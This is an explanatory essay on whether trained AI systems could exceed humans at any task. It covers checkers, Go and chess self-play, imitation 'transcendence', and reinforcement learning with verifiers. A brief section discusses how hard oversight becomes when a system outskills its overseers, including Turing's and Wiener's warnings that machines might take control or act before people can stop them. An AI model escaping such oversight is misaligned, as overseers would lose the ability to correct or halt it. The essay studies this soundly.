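# Could Learning Systems Become Superhuman at Any Task, and What Would That Mean for Controlling Them?

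## What the claim says and what counts as superhuman

A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on data or experience rather than from hand-written rules. Its builders choose an objective, such as raising a game score, lowering a crash penalty or winning a rater's approval, and repeatedly adjust the program to do better at it. Learning systems play board games, drive cars, predict the shapes of proteins and write prose. In chess and Go they passed the best human players years ago. Many researchers think the same kind of training could in principle produce better-than-human performance at any complex task, not only games. If they are right, people will have to direct and check machines that do the work better than humans can, which is why the claim comes up so often in discussions of AI safety.

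### A small example: checkers

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built one of the earliest learning systems in the 1950s. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote it.

The program looked a few moves ahead and gave a score to each position it could reach:

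$$\text{score} = \text{piece advantage} + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{16}x_{16}$$

Each $x$ compared the two sides on one feature of the board, and each weight $w$ set how much that feature counted. The program then chose the move that led to the best score, assuming good replies from the opponent. A rule like this, which determines what a system does in each situation, is called its policy. Samuel did not know the right weights, so he started with all sixteen equal and let training adjust them.

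At each turn the program compared the score it had given the board one move earlier with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the earlier score was +4 and the later one +10, the earlier score was probably too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had raised it and less to those that had lowered it. The program practiced by playing against a copy of itself, a method now known as self-play. One copy, Alpha, changed its weights during the game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After three losses, the program set Alpha's heaviest weight to zero, a crude way of moving it away from a bad set of weights.

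Samuel's first test ran to 28 games. He judged the play in the first seven "extremely poor". Some fairly good amateurs who tried the program between games 15 and 21 found it tricky but beatable, and by the end it was approaching the level of a "better-than-average player", though Samuel called the learning erratic. Despite this progress, Alpha won three of the first seven games and only two of the last seven, presumably because its opponent kept receiving its improvements.

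Nothing in this loop compares the program with a person. Samuel refused to supply standard openings, and he used the published games of masters only as a test. The program therefore does not stop adjusting when it matches its author or a champion. It can stop improving earlier, though, because it could weigh only the features on Samuel's list (38 besides piece advantage), and he admitted that he had been unable to define some concepts that expert players seemed to use. A learning system can get stuck well below human level or well above it.

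Human choices still shape the system through its objective. Samuel set the sign of the piece-advantage term by hand, as part of defining the program's task. If the sign were reversed, he noted, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and training would make it better at losing its pieces.

### Three claims in one

People who say that learning systems could become superhuman at anything may mean that, for any task with a definable objective, some learning system could do better than people. They may also mean that today's training methods can produce such systems, or that this will happen soon. These claims need different evidence, and each can be true while the next is false.

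A learning system can become superhuman at a task only if the task has headroom, a gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom because a careful adult already plays it perfectly, so even the best possible machine could only draw against one.

Even when a task leaves room for improvement, a particular method may still fail to achieve it. Samuel also tried having the program memorise positions and their scores instead of adjusting weights. This helped, but he concluded that reaching the level of human masters would take more storage than the roughly one million words his IBM 704 could search effectively.

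In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose that the field aim for an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. They suggest pursuing this through self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from raw data without human labels, and world models, which let a system plan by predicting the results of its actions. Whether such an AI is possible needs to be treated separately from whether these methods would produce it. They also argue that no system with finite resources could be good at every task at once. "Any task" can therefore mean that each task has some system that beats people at it, or that one system beats people at all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept something close to the first meaning and call the second infeasible.

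A method that eventually works may still be slow. A system trained to choose treatments that keep patients alive for twenty more years would have a clear objective and the same training loop as in checkers, but each round of real feedback would take twenty years. Forecasters also have a poor record on timing. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong about the date, but that isn't evidence about whether such machines are possible.

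### Better than whom, and by what measure

The word "superhuman" is as ambiguous as the word "any". *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) lists four meanings in use: better than the average person, better than the average expert, better than any individual, and better than all of humanity working together. A claim that a system is superhuman is not very informative unless it specifies the task, the group of people used for comparison, and the measure.

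The best-known attempt to define the comparison with humans is Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). They wanted a usable definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They grade performance by percentile among adults who have the relevant skill, and they grade breadth separately, so a system can be superhuman at only one thing.

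| Level | Performance needed | Narrow systems placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
| 2 Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson |
| 3 Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4 Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
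| 5 Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaZero and Stockfish (board games), AlphaFold (protein structure) |

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It was clearly superhuman compared with ordinary players, but it is at level 4 on Morris and colleagues' scale, one below the top. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from AGI, gives Deep Blue, AlphaGo and Watson as examples of superhuman performance. It includes Watson for beating two of the strongest human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. (Morris and colleagues list "Watson" without saying which version they rated.) The match results are undisputed, but whether they count as superhuman depends on the standard used. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers.

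Today's top chess programs count as superhuman under almost any standard. Shah and colleagues compare the top program's 2024 rating of 3643 with the highest human rating ever reached, 2882, and calculate an expected score of 98.8% for the program. This figure is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, but no plausible correction would close the 761-point gap.

Writing is a harder case because the levels scheme compares a system's English writing with that of everyone literate and fluent in English, which is not the group most readers have in mind. Among 200 million such adults, two million would still be level with or ahead of a system at the 99th percentile, presumably including most good novelists and journalists. The system could therefore be "exceptional" compared with fluent adults but mediocre compared with professionals.

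Beating the average driver's record is easier than beating that of a sober, experienced driver, because the average includes the crashes of people who were drunk, exhausted or newly licensed. The difficulty of the comparison also depends on the human's equipment. Morris and colleagues argue that a fair test of a self-driving car would compare it with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative. A stricter test could compare a system with a team of specialists and all their software, which would be much harder to beat than one person working without software.

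A good average can also hide bad failures. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 at the expert level because it made better pictures than most people can draw, but no higher because it also drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, a mistake few human illustrators would make. The average may matter most for pictures, but many people would care at least as much about the worst case for a self-driving car or a surgical robot.

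Whether a system is superhuman also depends on what "better" measures. A translation program that is slightly worse than a professional but a thousand times faster and nearly free is superhuman in speed and cost and subhuman in quality. Shah and colleagues point out that merely running human-level abilities at much greater scale and speed could produce results beyond anything people accomplish. Tests can also mislead. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, did better than most human candidates on several professional exams, including a bar exam. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* argues that this did not show it could practise law at that level, because a good exam score predicts good legal work only in humans.

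When human labels serve as the answer key, a system that corrects a labeller's mistake loses a mark. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) offers a statistical method for estimating how people and models would score against a perfect answer key, which nobody has. It finds that several language models of the time were, with high probability, superhuman on the tasks it re-examined. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) finds no real evidence for such claims in the same field, because the benchmarks had errors or treated the human side unfairly, though it adds that nobody could claim the opposite either. The 2021 result holds only under its assumptions, so the later paper's caution seems the better guide to that period. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, aims to make such measurement more rigorous by proposing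 a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities that a general system should be able to match.

Outperforming every human doesn't show how close a system is to the best possible performance. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. In their view, superhuman chess turned out to be an easy standard to meet because people are bad at chess. It is much less obvious whether people are also bad at driving or writing, compared with what is possible.

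### From Turing to an official assumption

The idea is about as old as the computer. In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Alan Turing said that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. He cited checkers programs that clearly outplayed their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of work and training. He expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level for a long time, but he thought that level would rise steadily.

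In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of superintelligence, the far end of the scale, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Claiming that one system could do this is much stronger than claiming that a system could outperform humans at a single task.

Wiener's point can apply to language models too, even though they begin by learning to predict text that people wrote. This is imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce what humans did. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, gave two reasons why such models need not level off at the skill of the humans they copy. They take in far more text than any person could read, and many then go through reinforcement learning, which makes responses that people rate as helpful more likely without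 anyone having to write such a response first. He noted that the models already seemed much better than people at guessing the next word of a text. This counts as superhuman skill, but it is a weak example because hardly anyone practises it, and doing it well is very different from writing well. His evidence that people can train a model to do some simple tasks more accurately than they can themselves is more relevant.

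By 2025 the idea had become a planning assumption at a leading AI company. Shah and colleagues call it "no human ceiling." In their summary, they say they see no fundamental obstacle that would keep systems at human level under the current approach to AI, broadly interpreted, so they treat greater abilities as a serious possibility to prepare for. In the body of the paper, they assume that progress will not stop when AI matches the most capable human at a given task. This second claim is stronger, because someone could see no obstacle and still doubt that progress will continue.

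Shah and colleagues give three reasons for the claim. Machines have already beaten the best people at several tasks. AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman ability should spread to more tasks. And the researchers looked for a principled argument that progress must stop at the human level and did not find one, which they admit is "somewhat anecdotal" evidence. The track record is solid, but it comes from games and protein structure, where results can be checked against rules or laboratory measurements. The trend towards generality is an extrapolation. When they wrote, the superhuman systems were narrow and the general systems were still mostly well below experts, though that description quickly became dated. The failed search is some evidence, because a ceiling at exactly the level of the best human would be an odd coincidence, and someone ought to be able to explain its cause.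 Together, these reasons would be thin support for a forecast about every task. I think they justify covering the case in a safety plan, but only if the claim is treated, as it is in the paper, as a possibility worth preparing for.

Separately from its assumption about the ceiling, the paper assumes that present methods will continue to dominate and that the timing is highly uncertain, with powerful systems plausible by 2030. Although it assumes no ceiling, it plans for systems at level 4 of the scheme above and leaves the new risks of superintelligence to later work.

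### Where control comes in

People usually supervise workers by drawing on their own understanding of the work. A newspaper editor knows enough about reporting to say what a story needs, spot a claim that looks wrong and stop the story before it runs. Controlling a machine similarly means getting it to do what people intend, noticing when it does not, and being able to correct or stop it.

People can keep some control over a program that outplays them. Samuel could still inspect his checkers program's weights, restore an earlier version or switch the machine off, although Wiener wrote that such programs had escaped the completely effective control of their makers. But Samuel could no longer tell a good move from a bad one more reliably than the program could. This did not matter in checkers, because the rules decide who won.

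Wiener's deeper worry was that people might be able to understand everything a machine does, but only too late to act, like a driver who sees a wall after the car can no longer stop. An off switch would be of little use if people couldn't tell when to press it. He compared their situation to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the patient's muscles work but he falls because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

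When a system is more skilled than its overseers, giving them more time to check its work may not help. If no human can verify an answer, or verifying it takes too many resources, people have no reliable basis for training the system or checking it. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between the system and its overseer widens, and for sufficiently powerful systems they plan to use AI to help judge the work of AI rather than rely on human overseers alone.

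## How training carries a system past the people it learned from

Language models are first trained by imitation learning, as was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which began by learning to predict the moves of strong human players. One might expect a system trained to copy people to end up no better than the best of them, because it should learn their mistakes along with their skill.

The objection holds for exact copying. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves it for an idealised case in which several experts answer the same kinds of question equally often. A model that learns the mixture of their answers perfectly, and answers by drawing from it at random, earns the experts' average score, which cannot exceed the best expert's. Real training differs from this case in several ways, some of which take a system much further than others.

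### Copying a crowd without its mistakes

Take an adviser who answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. Ask three such advisers, assume that their errors are independent, and go with the majority. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

A majority vote of three advisers is therefore right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven about 92%, although each adviser is still right only 70% of the time. The gain depends on the advisers making different mistakes. If all eleven learned from the same faulty textbook and get the same questions wrong, their majority vote is also right only 70% of the time.

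A model trained on many people's work can act like a vote among them, without anyone organising one. Suppose 40% of players find the good move in some chess position and the other 60% scatter across a dozen different blunders. A model that copies them learns roughly those proportions. It will blunder 60% of the time if it draws its move at random from what it learned, but it will play the good move if it always picks the most common one. Engineers control this with a setting called temperature. At 1, the model draws from its learned probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always takes the most likely option.

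Zhang and colleagues tested this by training three models on games from the chess site Lichess, using only games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data gave the moves as text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to various strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500, well above any player in their training games. At ordinary temperatures, the models did not outperform the players they were trained on, as the proof predicts.

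Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players make different blunders.

The model capped at 1500 did not exceed that rating. The researchers suspect that stronger players' games contain less variety, and they measured less variety in the moves. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player lacks knowledge that a 2000 player has, and a vote among 1500 players won't supply it. Zhang and colleagues say that correcting errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond those of human experts.

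Voting is only one way for a copying system to beat its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two others, using facts about a made-up world of people and places. Simulated experts, each knowing only part of this world, wrote paragraphs about it. A language model trained on those paragraphs had to complete the facts.

In the voting case, called skill denoising, the model got more than 80% of the facts right even though each of the 100 experts it learned from had only 20% right. This was possible because the experts' wrong answers were scattered over many names, so the right name was still the most common.

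In skill selection, the experts know different things and write mostly about what they know. Lawyers write more about law than chemists do, so a model that copies whatever people usually write about law is mostly copying lawyers. A model trained on experts who each knew 1% of the facts reached near-perfect accuracy, as long as there were many experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. The method fails when the people who write most about a topic are wrong about it.

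Skill generalisation means combining facts that don't all appear in any one source. For example, one expert might know who a woman's employer is and another might know where that employer was born, but nobody knows both facts, so nobody can say where the woman's employer was born. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing shortcuts. When it could write out the intermediate step first, it answered more than 60% correctly.

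These gains are superhuman in different senses. Selection explains why a chatbot can discuss more subjects than any person, but gives no reason to expect better legal answers than those of the best lawyers in the data. Denoising can beat every individual source at a single task, but only to the extent that the sources' mistakes are independent. Generalisation can produce an answer that nobody had, but only from pieces that people supplied. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out skill discovery, in which a system acquires an ability that none of its sources had in any form. For that, the system needs something better than human work to copy, or a way to tell good answers from bad ones without a human example.

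### Search and self-play

The version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 had learned first from human games and then from playing itself. DeepMind announced the next version, AlphaGo Zero, in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it started from random play and the rules, without human games.

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network and a search procedure, and each improves the other. Given a board position, the network produces a probability $p$ for each possible move and a value $v$, its estimate of who will win. The search then looks ahead by simulating 1,600 continuations. Each simulation favors moves with a high $p$, moves that led to good positions in earlier simulations, and moves that the search has not yet tried much. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities,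 $\pi$.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B 10%. The simulations start mostly with A, but they find that A loses a group of stones a few moves later, so the search tries B more often. If B ends up with 1,300 of the 1,600 simulations, its new probability is 81%. The program then trains the network to give B a probability closer to 81% before any search. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with B and can use its simulations to examine the moves that follow.

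In symbols, training reduces

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value estimate $v$ towards $z$, the actual result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The third keeps the network's adjustable numbers, $\theta$, from growing too large. The network still learns by imitation, but it imitates its own play after looking ahead with the search, and the search improves whenever the network does. The rules of Go determine $z$, and bad moves lose games, so the network can't overrate them for long.

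After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master, which used the same method with human data added, by 89 games to 11. The full program with this larger network had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network alone, playing its most probable move without search, had a rating of 3,055. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games. Even after 40 days of training to imitate the search, the network had learned only part of what search could add.

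Silver and colleagues trained another network of AlphaGo Zero's design to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours. This bears directly on the objection about copying, because the network that was better at predicting people ended up weaker at the game.

In 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that one version of the method, AlphaZero, could learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They trained a separate copy for each game and tested it against a leading program.

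| Game | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | about 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | won 91.2% of games | about 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | won 61% of games | about 13 days |

The training times are short partly because 5,000 specialised processors were generating games. The programs also ran on different hardware during the matches, so an exactly fair comparison is impossible. But AlphaZero examined far fewer chess positions than Stockfish, about 60,000 a second against 60 million, and still won when AlphaZero had only a tenth of the thinking time.

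The moves are further evidence that the method does more than refine human play. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, although players learn to make that type of move on the third or fourth. David Silver, who led the project, recalls in Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. He also says that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some for its own, which top professionals now study. In shogi, AlphaZero moved its king to the centre of the board, against established theory. Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major shogi titles, commented in DeepMind's *AlphaZero* announcement (2018) that this looked dangerous from a human perspective but that the program stayed in control.

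Board games suit this method unusually well. The program has the exact rules, so its simulations match the real game, and the result of each game is indisputable. Because the program plays against a copy of itself, it always has an opponent of the right strength. In Go, one of the two copies wins every game, so the program can learn from each game however badly both copies play. A driving simulator can offer some of these advantages, but only as far as it resembles real traffic. Most tasks that people do with language have no simulator.

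### Learning from a verifier

Some language tasks have answers that a machine can check. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. Such a program is called a verifier. When its results are used as the reward, reinforcement learning can run without a person marking each answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a main reason for recent progress in mathematics and coding. Creative writing has no such check, so developers use models trained to judge quality, whose scores are only proxies for it.

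In a widely used form of training with a verifier, called group relative policy optimisation, the model writes a group of answers to one question. The verifier gives each answer a reward $r_i$, 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Training then compares each reward with the group's mean $\bar r$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

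Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely, and those with a negative $A_i$ become less likely.

If the model writes 8 answers and 2 are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. The model shifts towards whatever it did in the two successful attempts. If only one answer had been right, it would have received about +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one.

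If all 8 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every $A_i$ is 0 and the rewards don't change the model. The same is true when all 8 are right, but then there is little left to learn. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore learns least from problems just beyond its reach, where it most needs to learn. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will get at least one right answer in only 0.8% of groups of 8. In self-play Go, by contrast, one player wins even when both are very weak, so there is still a difference in reward to learn from.

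*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives a theoretical result to the same effect. It proves that when the reward depends only on the final answer, any training method may in the worst case need exponentially many graded answers to improve much on the model it started from. Real problems are often easier than the worst case, since a model that can't solve a hard problem may learn something useful from an easier one. But the proof shows that having a verifier doesn't guarantee that training will get beyond the starting model in a reasonable time.

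### New abilities or sharper old ones?

This leads to a dispute about what reinforcement learning with verifiers does. Some researchers think it creates abilities that the starting model, usually called the base model, didn't have. Others think it sharpens the model, making it reliably produce answers it could already produce occasionally.

Researchers usually test this by counting how many problems a model solves when it gets several tries. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in one try, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in $k$ tries. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it within $k$ tries is $1 - (1 - p)^k$.

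The two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, before training, a model might have a 10% chance per try on 80 out of 100 problems and no chance on the rest, so its pass@1 is 8% and its pass@256 is almost exactly 80%. After training, it might have a 90% chance per try on 60 of the problems and no chance on the other 40. Its pass@1 has then risen to 54%, while its pass@256 has fallen to 60%. Someone who looked only at pass@1 would think the model had learned a great deal, even though it can now solve 20 fewer problems.

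Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They took base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and compared them with versions trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. They ran similar comparisons on coding and on questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one try at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 tries.

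A base model with hundreds of tries might find a right answer by guessing. Yue and colleagues checked by reading its reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it solved. For 24 out of 25, the reasoning was sound in at least one attempt. They concluded that the trained models' solutions were already within the base models' range, and that training had narrowed that range. Distillation, in which a model learns from the worked solutions of a stronger one, did widen it. They limited their conclusions to the training methods of the time, and suggested that larger-scale training or tasks with many steps might give different results.

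Some results from 2026 look like sharpening. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to recalling facts. On a standard set of factual questions, the trained models did as well with one or two tries as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. That makes sense if the models already contained the facts but seldom produced them on the first try. It is hard to see how practice with a verifier could have taught them facts that were new to them.

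Other results look more like new ability. *AuXSpec* (2026), published in November, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. The trained model solved 96.3% of the test problems within 256 tries, against 85.7% for the model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model never did, while the starting model solved one that the trained model never did. The trained model was ahead at every number of tries, so the crossing that Yue and colleagues saw did not occur. Its lead shrank from 13.0 points at 128 tries to 10.6 at 256, partly because it had few problems left to solve. It's unclear what would have happened at 10,000 tries.

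Several other claims of new ability rest on fewer tries. The trained search agent in *KARL* (2026), which looks up information over many steps, did better with its best of 2 attempts than its base model, GLM 4.5 Air, did with its best of 16. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that had not finished their initial training, and it improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. Both results are evidence against the idea that training only sharpens what a model can already do. But the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed more than 32 tries to catch up, so tests that stop at 16 or 32 can't rule out that the base models would catch up with more.

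Cai and colleagues measured how often models solved mathematics problems within 256 tries (pass@256). Across five models and three problem sets, ordinary reinforcement learning changed the average by −0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. Cai and colleagues' method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, they find problems at the edge of the model's ability, give the model a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and resume reinforcement learning. That is a large gain from very few examples, but the new ideas came from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that a verifier alone can supply them. The method also needs a teacher that can solve the problems, and no such teacher would exist at the edge of human knowledge. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) likewise makes the model more competent before reinforcement learning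 begins, rather than relying on trial and error to find the first success.

More informative rewards can help a model learn without a teacher's solutions at every step. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen3 model was trained to produce a particular movie quote, which it initially did about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only complete success failed, but giving partial credit along the way raised the rate to nearly 50%. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries, so by the pass@k test it could already do the task, although the paper presents the result as learning a new behaviour. This method also requires someone who knows the right answer well enough to give partial credit for it.

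The two descriptions may also apply to different stages of the same training run. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a model with a trillion parameters, far larger than those in most of these experiments. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. The paper interprets this as expansion followed by sharpening. However, it also describes the patterns that appeared in the first stage as having been dormant since the initial training, which is consistent with the view that training sharpens what is already there.

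Another approach is to find where the trained model departs from its base. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions again, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next word-pieces. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%.

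So the base model could do nearly all of the writing and lacked only a small number of decisions. Sharpening alone does not seem to supply them, because a direct attempt to favour answers to which the base model already gave a high probability brought no consistent improvement on these problems. The two models combined also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 tries, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Training had taught the model some good decisions but had also reduced the variety of its answers.

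These results suggest that training with a verifier mostly makes a model reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally. It can also enable a model to solve new tasks, but in these experiments that gain was modest or needed outside help. Such gains are more plausible when the starting model is undertrained for the task or the task has many steps.

### What would separate the two views

Part of the disagreement is about words. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in a sense every solution is "already there". Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would eventually produce a correct answer. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose asking instead what a model can produce within a stated budget of attempts, search and training. Elicitation then means making such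 behaviour more reliable, and creation means bringing new behaviour within the budget.

Their mathematics shows why this matters. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from where it started. Under such a penalty, the ideal result of training is

$$q(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here $p_0(y)$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $y$, $R(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A solution that the base model finds once in 10,000 tries would then appear about 69% of the time. One that it finds once in a billion tries would still appear only about once in 45,000. Both are the same reweighting of what was there before, but to a user the first would look like a brand-new skill and the second like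 no progress at all. (The formula describes the ideal end point. Actual training also has to come across the solution first.)

In a fair test, researchers would fix a large number of tries in advance, say 10,000, and set aside problems that the base model fails to solve in that many. They would then train the model on other problems, using only a verifier and no stronger teacher, and check its reasoning on the problems they had set aside. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the trained model should solve hardly any of these, and across problems generally the base model should catch up as the number of tries grows. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should keep its lead. *AuXSpec* comes closest to this test among the 2026 results, but it stops at 256 tries.

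Seeing what happens when training continues would be just as useful. Sharpening should stop producing gains once the model reliably does everything it could occasionally do before, and the levelling-off in *Ring-Zero* looks like this. In Go, each improvement made the next possible, and the program was still getting stronger long after it had passed every human player. If a language model likewise kept solving new problems round after round, with no better teacher to copy, it would be hard to say that training had only sharpened it.

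Sharpening could still take a model past human level, because it is limited by the best output the base model can occasionally produce, which may be better than the best a person can produce. If a model writes a correct proof of an unsolved theorem once in 10,000 attempts, a proof checker can identify it even though no human has seen such a proof, and training can then make that kind of success more common. The dispute is more about how far this can go before someone has to build a better base model.

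## What theory says about the limits

A proof could in principle show what training can never do, whereas experiments show only what it has done so far. Theorists have argued about two possible limits. There may be no method that can learn a given task in a reasonable time, or a system may learn the task perfectly and still barely beat people because they already perform close to the best possible level.

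### Is reward enough?

Four reinforcement learning researchers, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, made the broadest case that learning can reach any ability. In reinforcement learning, the reward at each step is a single number, and the system tries to make some total of these numbers as large as possible, for example

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The hypothesis is that intelligence, and the abilities that go with it, can be understood as serving this one aim.

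Suppose a squirrel's only reward is avoiding hunger. To do well, it has to tell good nuts from bad, collect them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff so that other animals don't steal them. That one reward leads to perception, planning, memory and a little social skill, because the squirrel needs them all to stay fed in its environment.

Silver and colleagues expect a simple reward in rich enough surroundings to produce abilities it doesn't directly reward, and many different rewards to produce much the same abilities. The hypothesis would be trivially true if it only meant that someone could invent a separate reward for each ability, such as a point for every grammatical sentence. Their main example is Go. Earlier researchers had divided the game into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, used a different method for each, and struggled to fit the parts together. AlphaZero's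 only reward was the result of each game, and it learned all the parts together.

This argument sets no limit at the human level, so if it is right, the pressure to improve continues beyond that level. The behaviour that earns the most reward includes, almost by definition, whatever abilities are needed to earn it, but it doesn't follow that trial and error will find that behaviour. For example, if the reward sits behind a lock with a 100-digit combination, the best policy is to enter the right combination, but no realistic amount of practice would discover it. The researchers accept this. They conjecture that powerful systems in complex environments will learn successfully, but they don't guarantee how much experience that would take, and they say that people can construct environments in which learning fails.

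A review in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the hypothesis so vague that it was almost meaningless, and complained that its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. This criticism is fair about generalizing from Go to everything else, but too harsh on the Go example itself, which is specific. The squirrel example shows only that evolution produced squirrels over an enormous amount of time.

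Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to the single number. Most real tasks involve several goals that conflict, and the usual way to turn them into one reward is to add them up with weights. Suppose a self-driving taxi can take a fast route that scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, a gentle route that scores 0 and 10, or a balanced route that scores 4 on both. If speed has weight $w$ and comfort $1-w$, the routes earn

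$$10w, \qquad 10(1-w), \qquad 4$$

Whatever $w$ is, one of the first two numbers is at least 5, so the taxi will never take the balanced route, even if every passenger would choose it.

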